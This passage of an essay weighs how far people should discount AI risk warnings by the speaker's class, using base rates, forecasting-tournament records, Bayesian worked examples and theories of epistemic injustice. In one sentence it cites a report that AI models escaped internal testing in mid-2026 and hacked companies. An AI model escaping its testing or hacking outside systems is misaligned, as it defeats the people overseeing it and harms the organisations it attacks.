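The history is less helpful to her than it sounds. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) covers the period from about the 1860s, when trains, mass production and electric light began to change ordinary people's lives. People talked a great deal about technological progress, but hardly anyone expected technology to end the world. The closest they came was worrying about coal supplies. Victorians did fear trains, and some doctors thought the motion was driving passengers mad. But that is very different from warning that everyone will die, and if we count only warnings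 that everyone will die, trains and electricity drop out of the class.

Most predictions of the literal end of the world have been religious. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), starts from the fact that every such prediction with a date now past was wrong. The essay also points out that nobody could look back on a correct one. Survivors would find a perfect record of failure however dangerous the world had been. The record is still evidence against particular methods, such as those of a preacher who has calculated five wrong dates from the Bible, but it is much weaker evidence against people who use other methods.

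We can look back on smaller disasters, as the psychiatrist Scott Alexander does on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is answering people who argue from a single false alarm, most recently in a thread about past fears of coffee. He says one could just as easily list dangers that people ignored for too long, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin, and the growing tension in Europe before the First World War. Anyone who counts old scares against warnings about AI needs to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible in principle.

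Some of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a false alarm. Very little went wrong with the world's computers on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years fixing the bug people were worried about.

Alexander also explains why one example of a false alarm is weak evidence. A person who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether 10% or 90% of alarms are false, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about one and should change nobody's mind. A false alarm drawn at random would be stronger evidence, because drawing one is nine times as likely if 90% of alarms are false as if 10% are. Coffee is also a poor example of a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

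Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that an eminent physicist can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that this happens often. So Alexander's reply answers the coffee example but doesn't show that the warners have a good record.

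### A movement that looks like a religion

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a different argument in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and published on his site, Idle Words. In his example, some people in robes and beads come to your door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. You talk to them for an hour and can't find a flaw in their case. If you take the "inside view" and judge their arguments on the merits, you should join them. But if you take the "outside view", you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude that they are a cult.

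Cegłowski thinks AI alarm also looks bad from outside. He says believers expect to build something with the powers of God, which will save or destroy them, and feel they must act now. He counts four ways a superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal, including by resurrecting the dead from other people's memories. He adds of the believers, "And of course, they need money!" He calls it "Religion 2.0", and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending the talk almost ten years later.

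He also objects to the arguments themselves. Stephen Hawking, he points out, could not have talked his cat into a carrier, so great intelligence may not bring much power over other creatures. But he says that even people who find the case for AI risk persuasive should hesitate because of what the movement is like, which is a nearly pure case of discounting by class.

There is a good reason for doing this. People who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in a field gain little by listening to more of them. Cegłowski gives himself as an example. As a young man in Vermont, he used to drive home at night listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and sometimes had to pull over because he was sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was too easy to persuade. He also cites an essay in which Alexander, the same blogger, describes reading one crackpot history after another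 and believing each in turn.

Matthew Gray replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence of being one. But he argues that if two people look like cranks and only one can give good reasons, a hearer who has listened to those reasons no longer needs to put much weight on looks. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and we have to examine their arguments and results to find out which can. Gray also objects that outside-view arguments work equally well against unusual views that are correct. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have answered that almost nobody in history has done so.

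Gray's example of the Wright brothers is weaker. He says that someone who bet against them, because so many people had wrongly believed they could fly, would have lost his money. He would have, but if he had also bet against every aspiring aviator before them, he would have won much more than he lost. The Wrights are a hand-picked success, just as coffee is a hand-picked false alarm. Gray is right that someone who understood the engineering could have done better still, but that only helps people who can follow the engineering.

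Cegłowski's own opening story also gives a reason not to rely on appearances. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. They calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. No one could have learned this by studying the social habits of the worried physicists. Cegłowski would answer that physicists understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our understanding of the mind is about as advanced as seventeenth-century alchemy. If so, calculation can't yet settle whether AI is dangerous, but that is little reason to feel safe.

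He doesn't count the movements that looked like cults or say how often they were wrong. The undergraduate essay comes closer, because it compares AI risk with climate change, which has a real record. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate. For AI, by contrast, the essay cites a 1973 report by James Lighthill, who found that AI researchers were disappointed with 25 years of work, and Japan's Fifth Generation Project, which spent $850 million and had achieved little when it ended in 1992. The writer is 95% confident that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones, but is unsure how much credibility they should lose for it, and still thinks AI is dangerous.

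The comparison with climate science is fair, since climate scientists have earned trust in a way that AI risk warners haven't. But the failed predictions about AI came mostly from people who were building it and promising quick results. Today's warners share their expectation of fast progress, though recent forecasts that turned out wrong have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil criticize the literature on existential risk from AI without relying on its resemblance to anything else. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found bold claims that the papers often failed to substantiate. Their finding gives a hearer reason to be wary of the literature, and it is grounded because it comes from reading the arguments.

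### People who profit from alarm

A warner might also be insincere. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, the signers accuse Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Salon (2024) makes a related charge against the whole movement, that the loudest "doomers" did more than their share to start the race they say could kill everyone. Some founded or funded the leading companies, and many others went to work there. Salon's charge is more about complicity than profit, but it raises the same suspicion that people who really believed the warning would have acted differently.

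City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports Anthropic's response to a researcher who resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the benefits and risks of AI. This may answer the researcher, but not the charge that the company gains from being known for its worries about AI.

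A better reply is that people with a product to sell normally say it is safe. When Thomas Edison spread alarm about electricity in the 1880s, he attacked his rival's alternating current and insisted that his own direct current was safe. It is more unusual for a company to warn that its own product might lead to human extinction, although the warning may convince investors that the product is powerful. It may also help the company win regulation that suits it, as the signers of the statement allege. The commercial motive therefore exists, but it is weaker and harder to identify than the critics suggest.

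Many warners also lack this motive. The researcher who left Anthropic gave up a job there, and a professor of philosophy earns the same whether or not she fears AI. Campaigners are a less clear case, since some are paid to raise the alarm. Even where the motive is plain, it only gives a hearer reason to ignore the speaker's word. If someone would issue the warning whether or not it was true, the warning is not evidence, and the danger is as probable as it was before he spoke.

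Here too, nobody seems to have counted how often people with a stake in an issue raise false alarms. Salon's case is about who helped to build the AI industry and doesn't provide that count.

### The choice of reference class

Even if someone did all this counting, a hearer would still have to decide which count to use. A reference class is the group of past cases that supplies a base rate, and the reference class problem is that every case belongs to many groups, with different rates. The CIA's handbook specified the class in the fighter plane puzzle, and at Agnes's club the class was the people in the building, but a warning about AI has no class specified in advance.

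Zach Freitas-Groff shows how much depends on the choice. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble, and estimates from each of them the chance of human extinction over fifty years. He stresses that the exercise is rough. These are some of his averages:

| What superhuman AI is compared with | Average estimate of extinction |
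|---|---|
| A newly capable species that displaces others | 6.69% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.005% |

The first figure is more than 1,200 times the last. People who start from a base rate will find the warners reasonable if they think of AI as a new species, as humans once were to the mammoths, and hysterical if they think of it as one of many possible causes of human extinction.

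The figure for inventions uses the same fact as Guo's argument, that no invention has ever caused human extinction. The observed rate is therefore zero, but a short record without an extinction can't prove that the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard correction, which adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is 0.5 divided by *n* + 1. If ten past inventions seemed threatening, that gives 4.5%. If eighty did, it gives 0.6%. He acknowledges that deciding which inventions to count is subjective.

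Critics call this sort of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps returning to its favourite class. Freitas-Groff accepts the criticism but still finds the exercise useful, since some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them at least shows what a person must believe to reach a high or low number. By combining the classes in different ways, he gets a starting estimate between one in 10,000 and one in six that AI causes human extinction by 2070. The class of "warners" includes both people who say 5%, which is well inside that range, and people who say 90%, which is far outside it and needs strong further arguments.

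These figures also describe events rather than speakers. A hearer who wants to discount a *person* needs a class of people, and again has to choose which one. Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor who also runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One hearer might class him with physicists who assess physical dangers, another with campaigners, and another with prophets. No one has published an accuracy rate for any of these groups that we could use to decide how far to believe him.

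### What forecasters got right and wrong

The nearest thing to a measured record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The "concerned" group, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters (people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting contests), put it at 0.12%.

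We don't have the ideal evidence, which would be many years of scores comparing those two camps, but we do have a larger tournament from 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them.

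The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that result and three benchmark tests, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The experts, who were less wrong, also included more of the people worried about AI risk.

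Warners should be careful with this result. All four questions depended on the speed of AI progress, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The experts also overestimated progress in other technologies. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters said $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air was sixty times too high, and the superforecasters' was thirty-two times too high. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps they expect every technology to advance quickly and happened to be right about this one.

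The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters, of either kind, were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither sceptics nor warners can claim that the best forecasters agree with them.

Short-run accuracy may be a poor test of this sort of judgement, because someone who always predicts that there will be no disaster will score very well until one happens. A simple rule that predicted no change did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

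### How the warnings have fared by late 2026

Warners have made few predictions specific enough to fail, which protects them from embarrassment but also keeps them from earning much credit. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said that AI might become smarter than people within five to twenty years. Nobody can call that wrong before 2043. Gray's reply to Cegłowski rests on claims with no dates.

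Some of what the warners expected has begun to happen. Cegłowski joked about an AI that would get onto the internet and "hack its way into anything it likes", while Gray argued that an AI with an internet connection would not need a body. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that in mid-2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Cegłowski also said that AI systems had nothing one could "recursively tweak" to improve them, but the leading companies are now trying to get AI to build better AI. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because nobody could test it by experiment, which was fair in 2016 but isn't now. These developments support the early steps of the warners' argument, but they don't show that the last step, in which humanity permanently loses control, will follow.

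Warners have had misses as well. Gray listed as a central belief that AI could improve itself in a loop, with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years". He said only that this could happen, but no company has reported anything so fast. In 2023 the Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, suggested strict rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, arguing that such models might threaten humanity's existence if they were badly misaligned. Developers had already released models that large, and no such threat appeared. This was a proposal for regulation, not a forecast, but the threshold now looks much too low. Critics also cite GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI held back for some months in 2019, but the company was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction.

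But a handful of hits and misses is no better a sample than coffee was. A proper record would include every dated prediction warners have made, fixed before anyone knew the outcome, and nobody seems to have compiled one. The tournament will provide a little more evidence in 2030, when its next questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book Cegłowski was attacking, will by then have affirmed that AI with general human-level abilities exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

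### Who the warners are now

AI risk warners were easier to describe as a single movement when Cegłowski spoke in 2016. By 2026 they were quarrelling in public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

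Some of the signers are warners by any definition, including Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Others are far from being warners. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as "Beff Jezos", founded a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. Émile Torres campaigns against the transhumanist ideas that Cegłowski found so religious. The list also has Fields medallists, novelists, climate activists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

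They could all sign because signing the statement doesn't require a view about catastrophe. In its first sentence, the signers complain that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control while racing to build it. A signer may share that fear, or may think it is nonsense and object to a company using it to gain power. Signing CAIS's earlier and more famous *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* required more, because its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", though even they didn't commit to a probability or a date.

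The signers' jobs vary as much as their beliefs. Many are professors with no obvious stake. Some work for groups that exist to warn about AI. A few, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, may have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, whatever they think about extinction.

Many of the people calling for caution work for the companies under attack. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement for employees of the leading AI developers, had 1,134 signatures by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's and 191 from Google's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. A hearer who suspects that warners are out for profit has some reason to suspect Amodei, but little reason to suspect a mathematician at Oxford. And if he knows only that someone signed the November statement, he can't tell whether she agrees with Soares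 or with Pinker.

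## How much accuracy does a hearer lose by ignoring the class?

The analyst in the jet case knew the mix of planes in the area and the pilot's score in a fair test. Someone who hears a warning about AI has neither figure. AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no observed rate to use. Nobody has tested whether the people giving the warnings can pick out the dangerous systems from a mix of dangerous and harmless ones. The best we can do is invent some numbers and see how much the answer depends on them.

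### An invented example

Suppose a hearer gives some catastrophe a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, before somebody warns her about it. A discerning speaker would give this warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds rise to 4 to 19, or about 17%. An alarmist would give the warning 96% of the time if the danger were real and 80% if it weren't. His likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so her estimate rises to about 6%.

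Knowing which kind of speaker she is listening to therefore improves the hearer's accuracy by up to eleven percentage points. But a speaker's class rarely reveals which kind he is, because most classes contain both. Suppose there are two equally large classes of warner, and alarmists make up 30% of one and 70% of the other.

| What the hearer knows about the speaker | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate after the warning |
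|---|---|---|
| He is discerning | 4 | 17% |
| 30% of his class are alarmists | 2.2 | 11% |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8% |
| 70% of his class are alarmists | 1.5 | 7% |
| He is an alarmist | 1.2 | 6% |

A hearer who ignores the class ends at 8% whoever is speaking, which is about two points too low for one class and one point too high for the other. That error is probably too small to change what she does. Her starting point matters far more. After a warning from a discerning speaker, a hearer who began at 0.5% would end at 2%, and one who began at 20% would end at 50%.

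### One record in two places

A record of failed warnings can make a hearer doubt the claim or doubt the speaker. Pettigrew similarly separates what the jurors thought of Tom Robinson's story from what they thought of his honesty. The political scientist John Mueller mainly doubts the claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), he recalls that H. G. Wells announced that the end of life was close at hand, and that Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. He sees the alarm about AI as another case of the same alarmism. Other critics doubt the speaker, saying that this sort of person always raises false alarms.

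A hearer can easily count the same record twice by using it for both doubts. In a hypothetical record of 1,000 new technologies, 50 led to disaster. Discerning speakers warned about 40 of those 50, and also about 190 of the 950 harmless ones. Of their 230 warnings, 83% were false alarms.

A hearer who knows this record should give a new warning a 17% chance of being right, the share of these speakers' past warnings that came true. Suppose instead that he starts at 5%, because few technologies lead to disaster, and then uses their record of 40 right warnings to 190 wrong ones as the likelihood ratio. Multiplying his odds by that ratio gives about 1%, so he ends up *less* worried than before the warning, even though these speakers are four times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it isn't. So many of their warnings failed mainly because disasters are rare, and he had already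 allowed for that by starting at 5%.

We can't judge how good the warners are from their failure rate alone. If 17% of technologies led to disaster and the warnings were worthless, 83% of the warnings would still be false alarms. The same would be true if only 1% of technologies led to disaster and a warning multiplied the odds by about 20. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how often the warners kept quiet about technologies that turned out to be harmless, and people who list false alarms don't record that.

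A hearer can properly use one record to estimate both how common an event is and how reliable witnesses are, if she separates what it shows about each. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) models this. A false report is a reason to think the event less common, because it didn't happen on that occasion, and a reason to think witnesses less reliable, because one said it did. The model starts with no information about how common the event is and assumes that witnesses err at some unknown rate below 20%. With no other evidence, its formulas give 90% confidence in a first report. After one known false report, the odds of the event fall from even to 1 to 2, and the likelihood ratio of the next report falls from 9 to 6.5, so confidence in that report is 76%. These assumptions would give predictions of doom far too much credence, but the method doesn't count any evidence twice.

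### Warnings that nobody can confirm

No one alive can have seen a warning of human extinction come true, so we can learn from history only about the false ones. Even a complete list of past warnings would not let a hearer calculate a likelihood ratio for the people who gave them.

Some writers claim that our survival is a biased guide to how dangerous the past was, since we couldn't have observed anything else. They call the histories that nobody could observe the "anthropic shadow". *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that there is no such bias, and I think an example supports this. A woman who has survived twenty rounds of Russian roulette has good reason to suspect that the gun is empty, even though she could never have observed herself losing. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, her chance of surviving that long would be under 3%. In the same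 way, our long survival is good evidence that volcanoes and asteroids rarely kill everyone, but much weaker evidence about a technology that is only a few years old.

We can learn more from smaller catastrophes, because people survive to check the predictions. In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo sets religious prophecies aside and considers only warnings that many relevant experts supported. He thinks of four: overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. He counts only overpopulation as false. But he is working from memory, and he counts the others as true partly because he thinks people acted in time. This is plausible for the ozone layer, since scientists could measure the damage. It is harder to check for nuclear war, and anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster.

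Tetlock, the psychologist who studied forbidden base rates, is better known for testing forecasters. He has them define an outcome precisely and set a deadline, then waits to see whether it happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the outcome is everyone's death. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems forecast the harm that AI will do, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford thinks the smaller losses, which we can observe, may be informative about the larger ones. How informative is uncertain, because a forecaster could understand fraud and hacking very well and still misjudge extinction.

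Some warners now give dates and probabilities. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from living normally. He includes outcomes that many people would survive, such as a major war, so the public will be able to check the forecast. If the year passes quietly, he should lose only a little credibility. He gave a quiet year 80% and a sceptic might have given it 99%, so it would favour the sceptic by 1.24 to 1. Ten quiet years, with the same forecasts each year, would favour the sceptic by more than 8 to 1.

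The same reasoning limits what Mueller can conclude from his examples. The absence of a nuclear war counts heavily against Morgenthau, who thought one was unavoidable, but hardly at all against someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance.

### A speaker's own record

Evidence about an individual speaker can quickly make his class unimportant. Suppose the hearer in the invented example finds that the speaker kept quiet during three earlier scares that came to nothing. A discerning speaker keeps quiet about something harmless 80% of the time and an alarmist 20% of the time, so three silences are 64 times as probable from a discerning speaker as from an alarmist. If he now gives a warning, her estimate should rise to 16% for a speaker from the class with many alarmists and 17% for one from the other class. The gap was more than three points before she looked him up.

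Some AI risk warners have records of this kind, though mostly for predictions about AI progress. The best-known example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one of its endings, AI kills almost everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The rest were still emerging or too early to test.

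*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) ranks the scenario *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the past 18 months. Superforecasters, whose record as a class is excellent, were again among those who underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better, but in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd reports that it seems to have solved one in September 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had also written an essay in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, describing what 2026 would look like. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". On the speed of AI progress, a hearer who judged speakers by their class would have trusted the superforecasters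 over Kokotajlo and been less accurate.

Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, gives the warners little credit for their successful predictions. He calls them a "millenarian death cult" and says they write "design documents, not forecasts". In his view, they learn what the AI companies plan to do, and the companies then spend trillions of dollars doing it. This may well explain the successes, but knowing whose plans to take seriously is a large part of forecasting, and the superforecasters could have read the same plans. Recht's objection is stronger as a reason not to infer too much from the successes, because someone who correctly predicts how fast companies will build AI may still be wrong about whether people will lose control of it.

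A personal record can count against a warner too. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel examines the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed many of the early arguments for AI risk. As a young man, Yudkowsky believed nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel thinks this and other examples suggest a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, though he admits that he chose the examples that came to mind. A critic replied that researchers with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. Both could be right, since someone can be excellent at producing new ideas but poor at estimating probabilities. A hearer who can fully assess Yudkowsky's reasons has less need to consider his record or class, as he argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, but few hearers can do this.

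### Counting heads

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of many people's forecasts in the 2022 tournament was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts helps when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, but much less when they have learned from one another and make the same ones.

If a second discerning speaker reaches the same conclusion independently of the first, the hearer should multiply her odds by four again, which raises her probability from 17% to 46%. Five such speakers in total would raise it to 98%, but only if each reached the conclusion independently. She should not be that sure of a catastrophe because five people who read the same book signed the same letter.

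Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a hearer knows the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds support only if the follower is more likely to agree when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. These followers agree either way, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the hearer should stay at 17%. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions, as long as he is no more likely to adopt the true ones than the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

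Some people who warn of AI risk probably fit this description. Garfinkel noticed that Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity", which said that everyone was almost certain to die soon, strongly affected readers even though it contained no significant new arguments. They seem to have been responding to Yudkowsky's belief in what he wrote.

However, a person who learns an argument from someone else can still add evidence by testing it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, publicly dismissed AI risk, then came to take it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. If a skeptic like him is one and a half times as likely to come to accept the warning when it is true as when it is false, his agreement should raise the hearer's probability that it is true from 17% to 24%.

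Dependence among warners may therefore be the most useful thing to know about them as a class, since a hearer who overlooks it could end up 98% confident when she should be about 17% confident. But it gives her no reason to trust any one warner less because, as Goldman points out, followers who believe exactly what a guru believes are as reliable as he is. She can therefore give the first warner she hears full weight, even if the fifth adds no further evidence.

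Sceptics also repeat one another's examples, so many sceptics may provide little more evidence than one. Failed warnings can overlap in the same way. Recht cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which supported similar ideas with a computer model. A hearer counting failures should treat these as closer to one failure than two.

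### Which classes are worth knowing about?

A hearer who ignores the class loses a lot of accuracy when the class has a long record and its members share a method. The clearest case is people who calculate the date of the end of the world from scripture, but people who warn of AI risk don't usually reach their conclusions that way.

Financial interest can matter just as much. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs and the non-profits were always right. Then even if the company-funded researchers never rejected a good drug, they would have approved 33 of every 38 bad ones. Their approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, making it even weaker evidence than the alarmist's warning. The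 real difference may be smaller, because companies may fund the more promising drugs, but a reader who ignored the funding would probably lose a good deal of accuracy.

That study is about research that favours the sponsor's product, so it gives a reason to distrust an AI company that says its models are safe. It is much less relevant to a company that warns they are dangerous, and nobody has made a similar count of such warnings.

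For people who raise alarms about technology in general, the loss of accuracy from ignoring the class is unknown for the same reason. For a prominent warner with a record of dated predictions, the loss is probably small, since the hearer can look up the record. An unknown person who signs an open letter has no such record, so the class might matter if we had reliable figures for it. Without those figures, a hearer who ignores the reputation of "doomers" when judging the signer has no base rate to neglect.

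## Is an AI risk warner wronged by being judged as one of a class?

Suppose Ruth, a software engineer, tells her neighbour Daniel that AI might one day kill everyone. Daniel thinks "doomer" and stops listening before she has given a reason. He may have missed something worth knowing. Philosophers don't seem to have asked whether he has also wronged someone like Ruth.

The large literature on AI and epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers, usually covers wrongs that AI helps to commit. Mollema's *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (2025) lists sources such as opaque algorithms, automated prejudice and the exclusion of the global South from decisions about AI. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed's *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) examines how generative AI can amplify testimonial injustice and damage the ways people decide what to trust. We therefore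 have to judge Ruth's case by applying accounts that philosophers devised for other cases.

Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, similarly compares testimonial injustice with the way people treat AI systems. People argue with these systems about history and accept their corrections, but tend to dismiss out of hand anything a system says about its own feelings. The comparison keeps the structure of a prejudgement, because people discount the statement for the kind of speaker it comes from before they consider it. Petruzella leaves out social identity, power and harm to the speaker, since AI systems belong to no oppressed group and, as far as anyone knows, don't suffer when people disbelieve them. Daniel's treatment of Ruth has the same structure and also lacks most of the social background, but Ruth is a person, so Daniel can certainly wrong her.

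### How Ruth differs from Franklin

Ruth put herself in a class by speaking, whereas the woman at the Cosmos Club classed John Hope Franklin by his race, which he did not choose, before he had said a word. This difference doesn't settle whether the discount is fair, because people also choose their politics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* lists political identity, along with gender and social class, among the grounds on which hearers wrongly deny people credibility.

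Ruth did not choose the label "doomer" either. In a 1963 experiment that Gendler cites, Tajfel and Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of lines. When the longer lines all had one label and the shorter lines another, people exaggerated the difference between the shortest long line and the longest short one. The word "doomer" may similarly lead a hearer to think that somebody who puts the risk at 5% is much like somebody who says 90% and quite unlike a sceptic who says 2%.

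In Gendler's cases, injustice produced the statistics. The woman at the Cosmos Club relied on a pattern created by a history of exclusion, and so wronged another victim of that exclusion. No similar injustice produced the reputation of doomers. If a count showed that they had raised many false alarms, the main reasons would probably be that disasters are rare and that some warners had predicted badly. Ruth could object to being judged by other people's mistakes, but she couldn't say that society had forced those people to make them.

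Ridicule might complicate this. Carien Smith's *A Flock of Dodos and the Battle Against the Zombies* (2025) discusses evidence that the UN climate panel's reports err on the side of caution, perhaps because the scientists fear a backlash. If careful AI researchers kept quiet for the same reason, too many of the remaining public warners would be people who don't mind looking foolish, and the class would look worse than the opinion deserves. A critic who then pointed out how few respectable researchers share Ruth's fear would be relying on evidence whose value depends on the prejudice in question. Petruzella, following the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, calls such evidence contaminated. This may have happened in AI to some extent, but fear didn't stop more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies from signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

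Those signatures also show that warners hardly resemble an oppressed group. They include a Turing Award winner and the chief executive of a leading AI company, and some listeners probably give such people more credence than they deserve. Among other listeners, the label lowers a speaker's standing, but it doesn't make it harder to rent a flat or get a fair trial.

The most important difference is that Ruth belongs to her group only because of what she has said, while a black man at the club belongs to his whatever he says. Daniel may doubt Ruth simply because he thinks extinction is very unlikely. He would then doubt anyone who predicted it, and he need not have a low opinion of Ruth in particular.

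An opinion can also be evidence of how a person thinks. In the invented example with equal numbers of discerning speakers and alarmists, a hearer who knows nothing about the speaker raises her estimate of the risk from 5% to 8% when he gives his warning. Since alarmists warn far more often, she should also raise her estimate that he is an alarmist from 50% to 78%. That inference is reasonable, but the 8% already accounts for it. If she treats the 78% as a new reason for doubt and discounts the warning again, she counts the same evidence twice and ends at 7%.

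Taken to an extreme, this mistake would make it impossible to warn a hearer about AI risk. Suppose a colleague whose judgement Daniel has trusted for twenty years reads about AI and becomes worried. If Daniel counts anyone who voices that worry as a doomer, and never believes doomers, he will stop trusting the colleague on the subject as soon as the colleague tells him.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about conspiracy theories. Generalists think we can evaluate them as a class, and particularists think we must take each one on its merits. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that this disagreement, as it stands, is merely verbal, because each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory". If the term covers every theory on which people conspired, it includes the true story of Watergate, but if it covers only theories that people hold in defiance of the evidence,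 we can safely reject them all. "Doomer" is ambiguous in the same way. Daniel would have good reason to ignore someone who expects doom whatever the evidence shows, but he has learned only that Ruth thinks a catastrophe is possible.

According to *The Normative Turn in Conspiracy Theory Theory?*, philosophers who study conspiracy theories now also ask whether it is unjust to dismiss such theories, and a largely unstated disagreement about how much conspiring goes on underlies that question. Something similar probably happens with AI. People who already think AI is dangerous will find it easier to believe that Daniel has wronged Ruth.

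### Prejudice against an opinion

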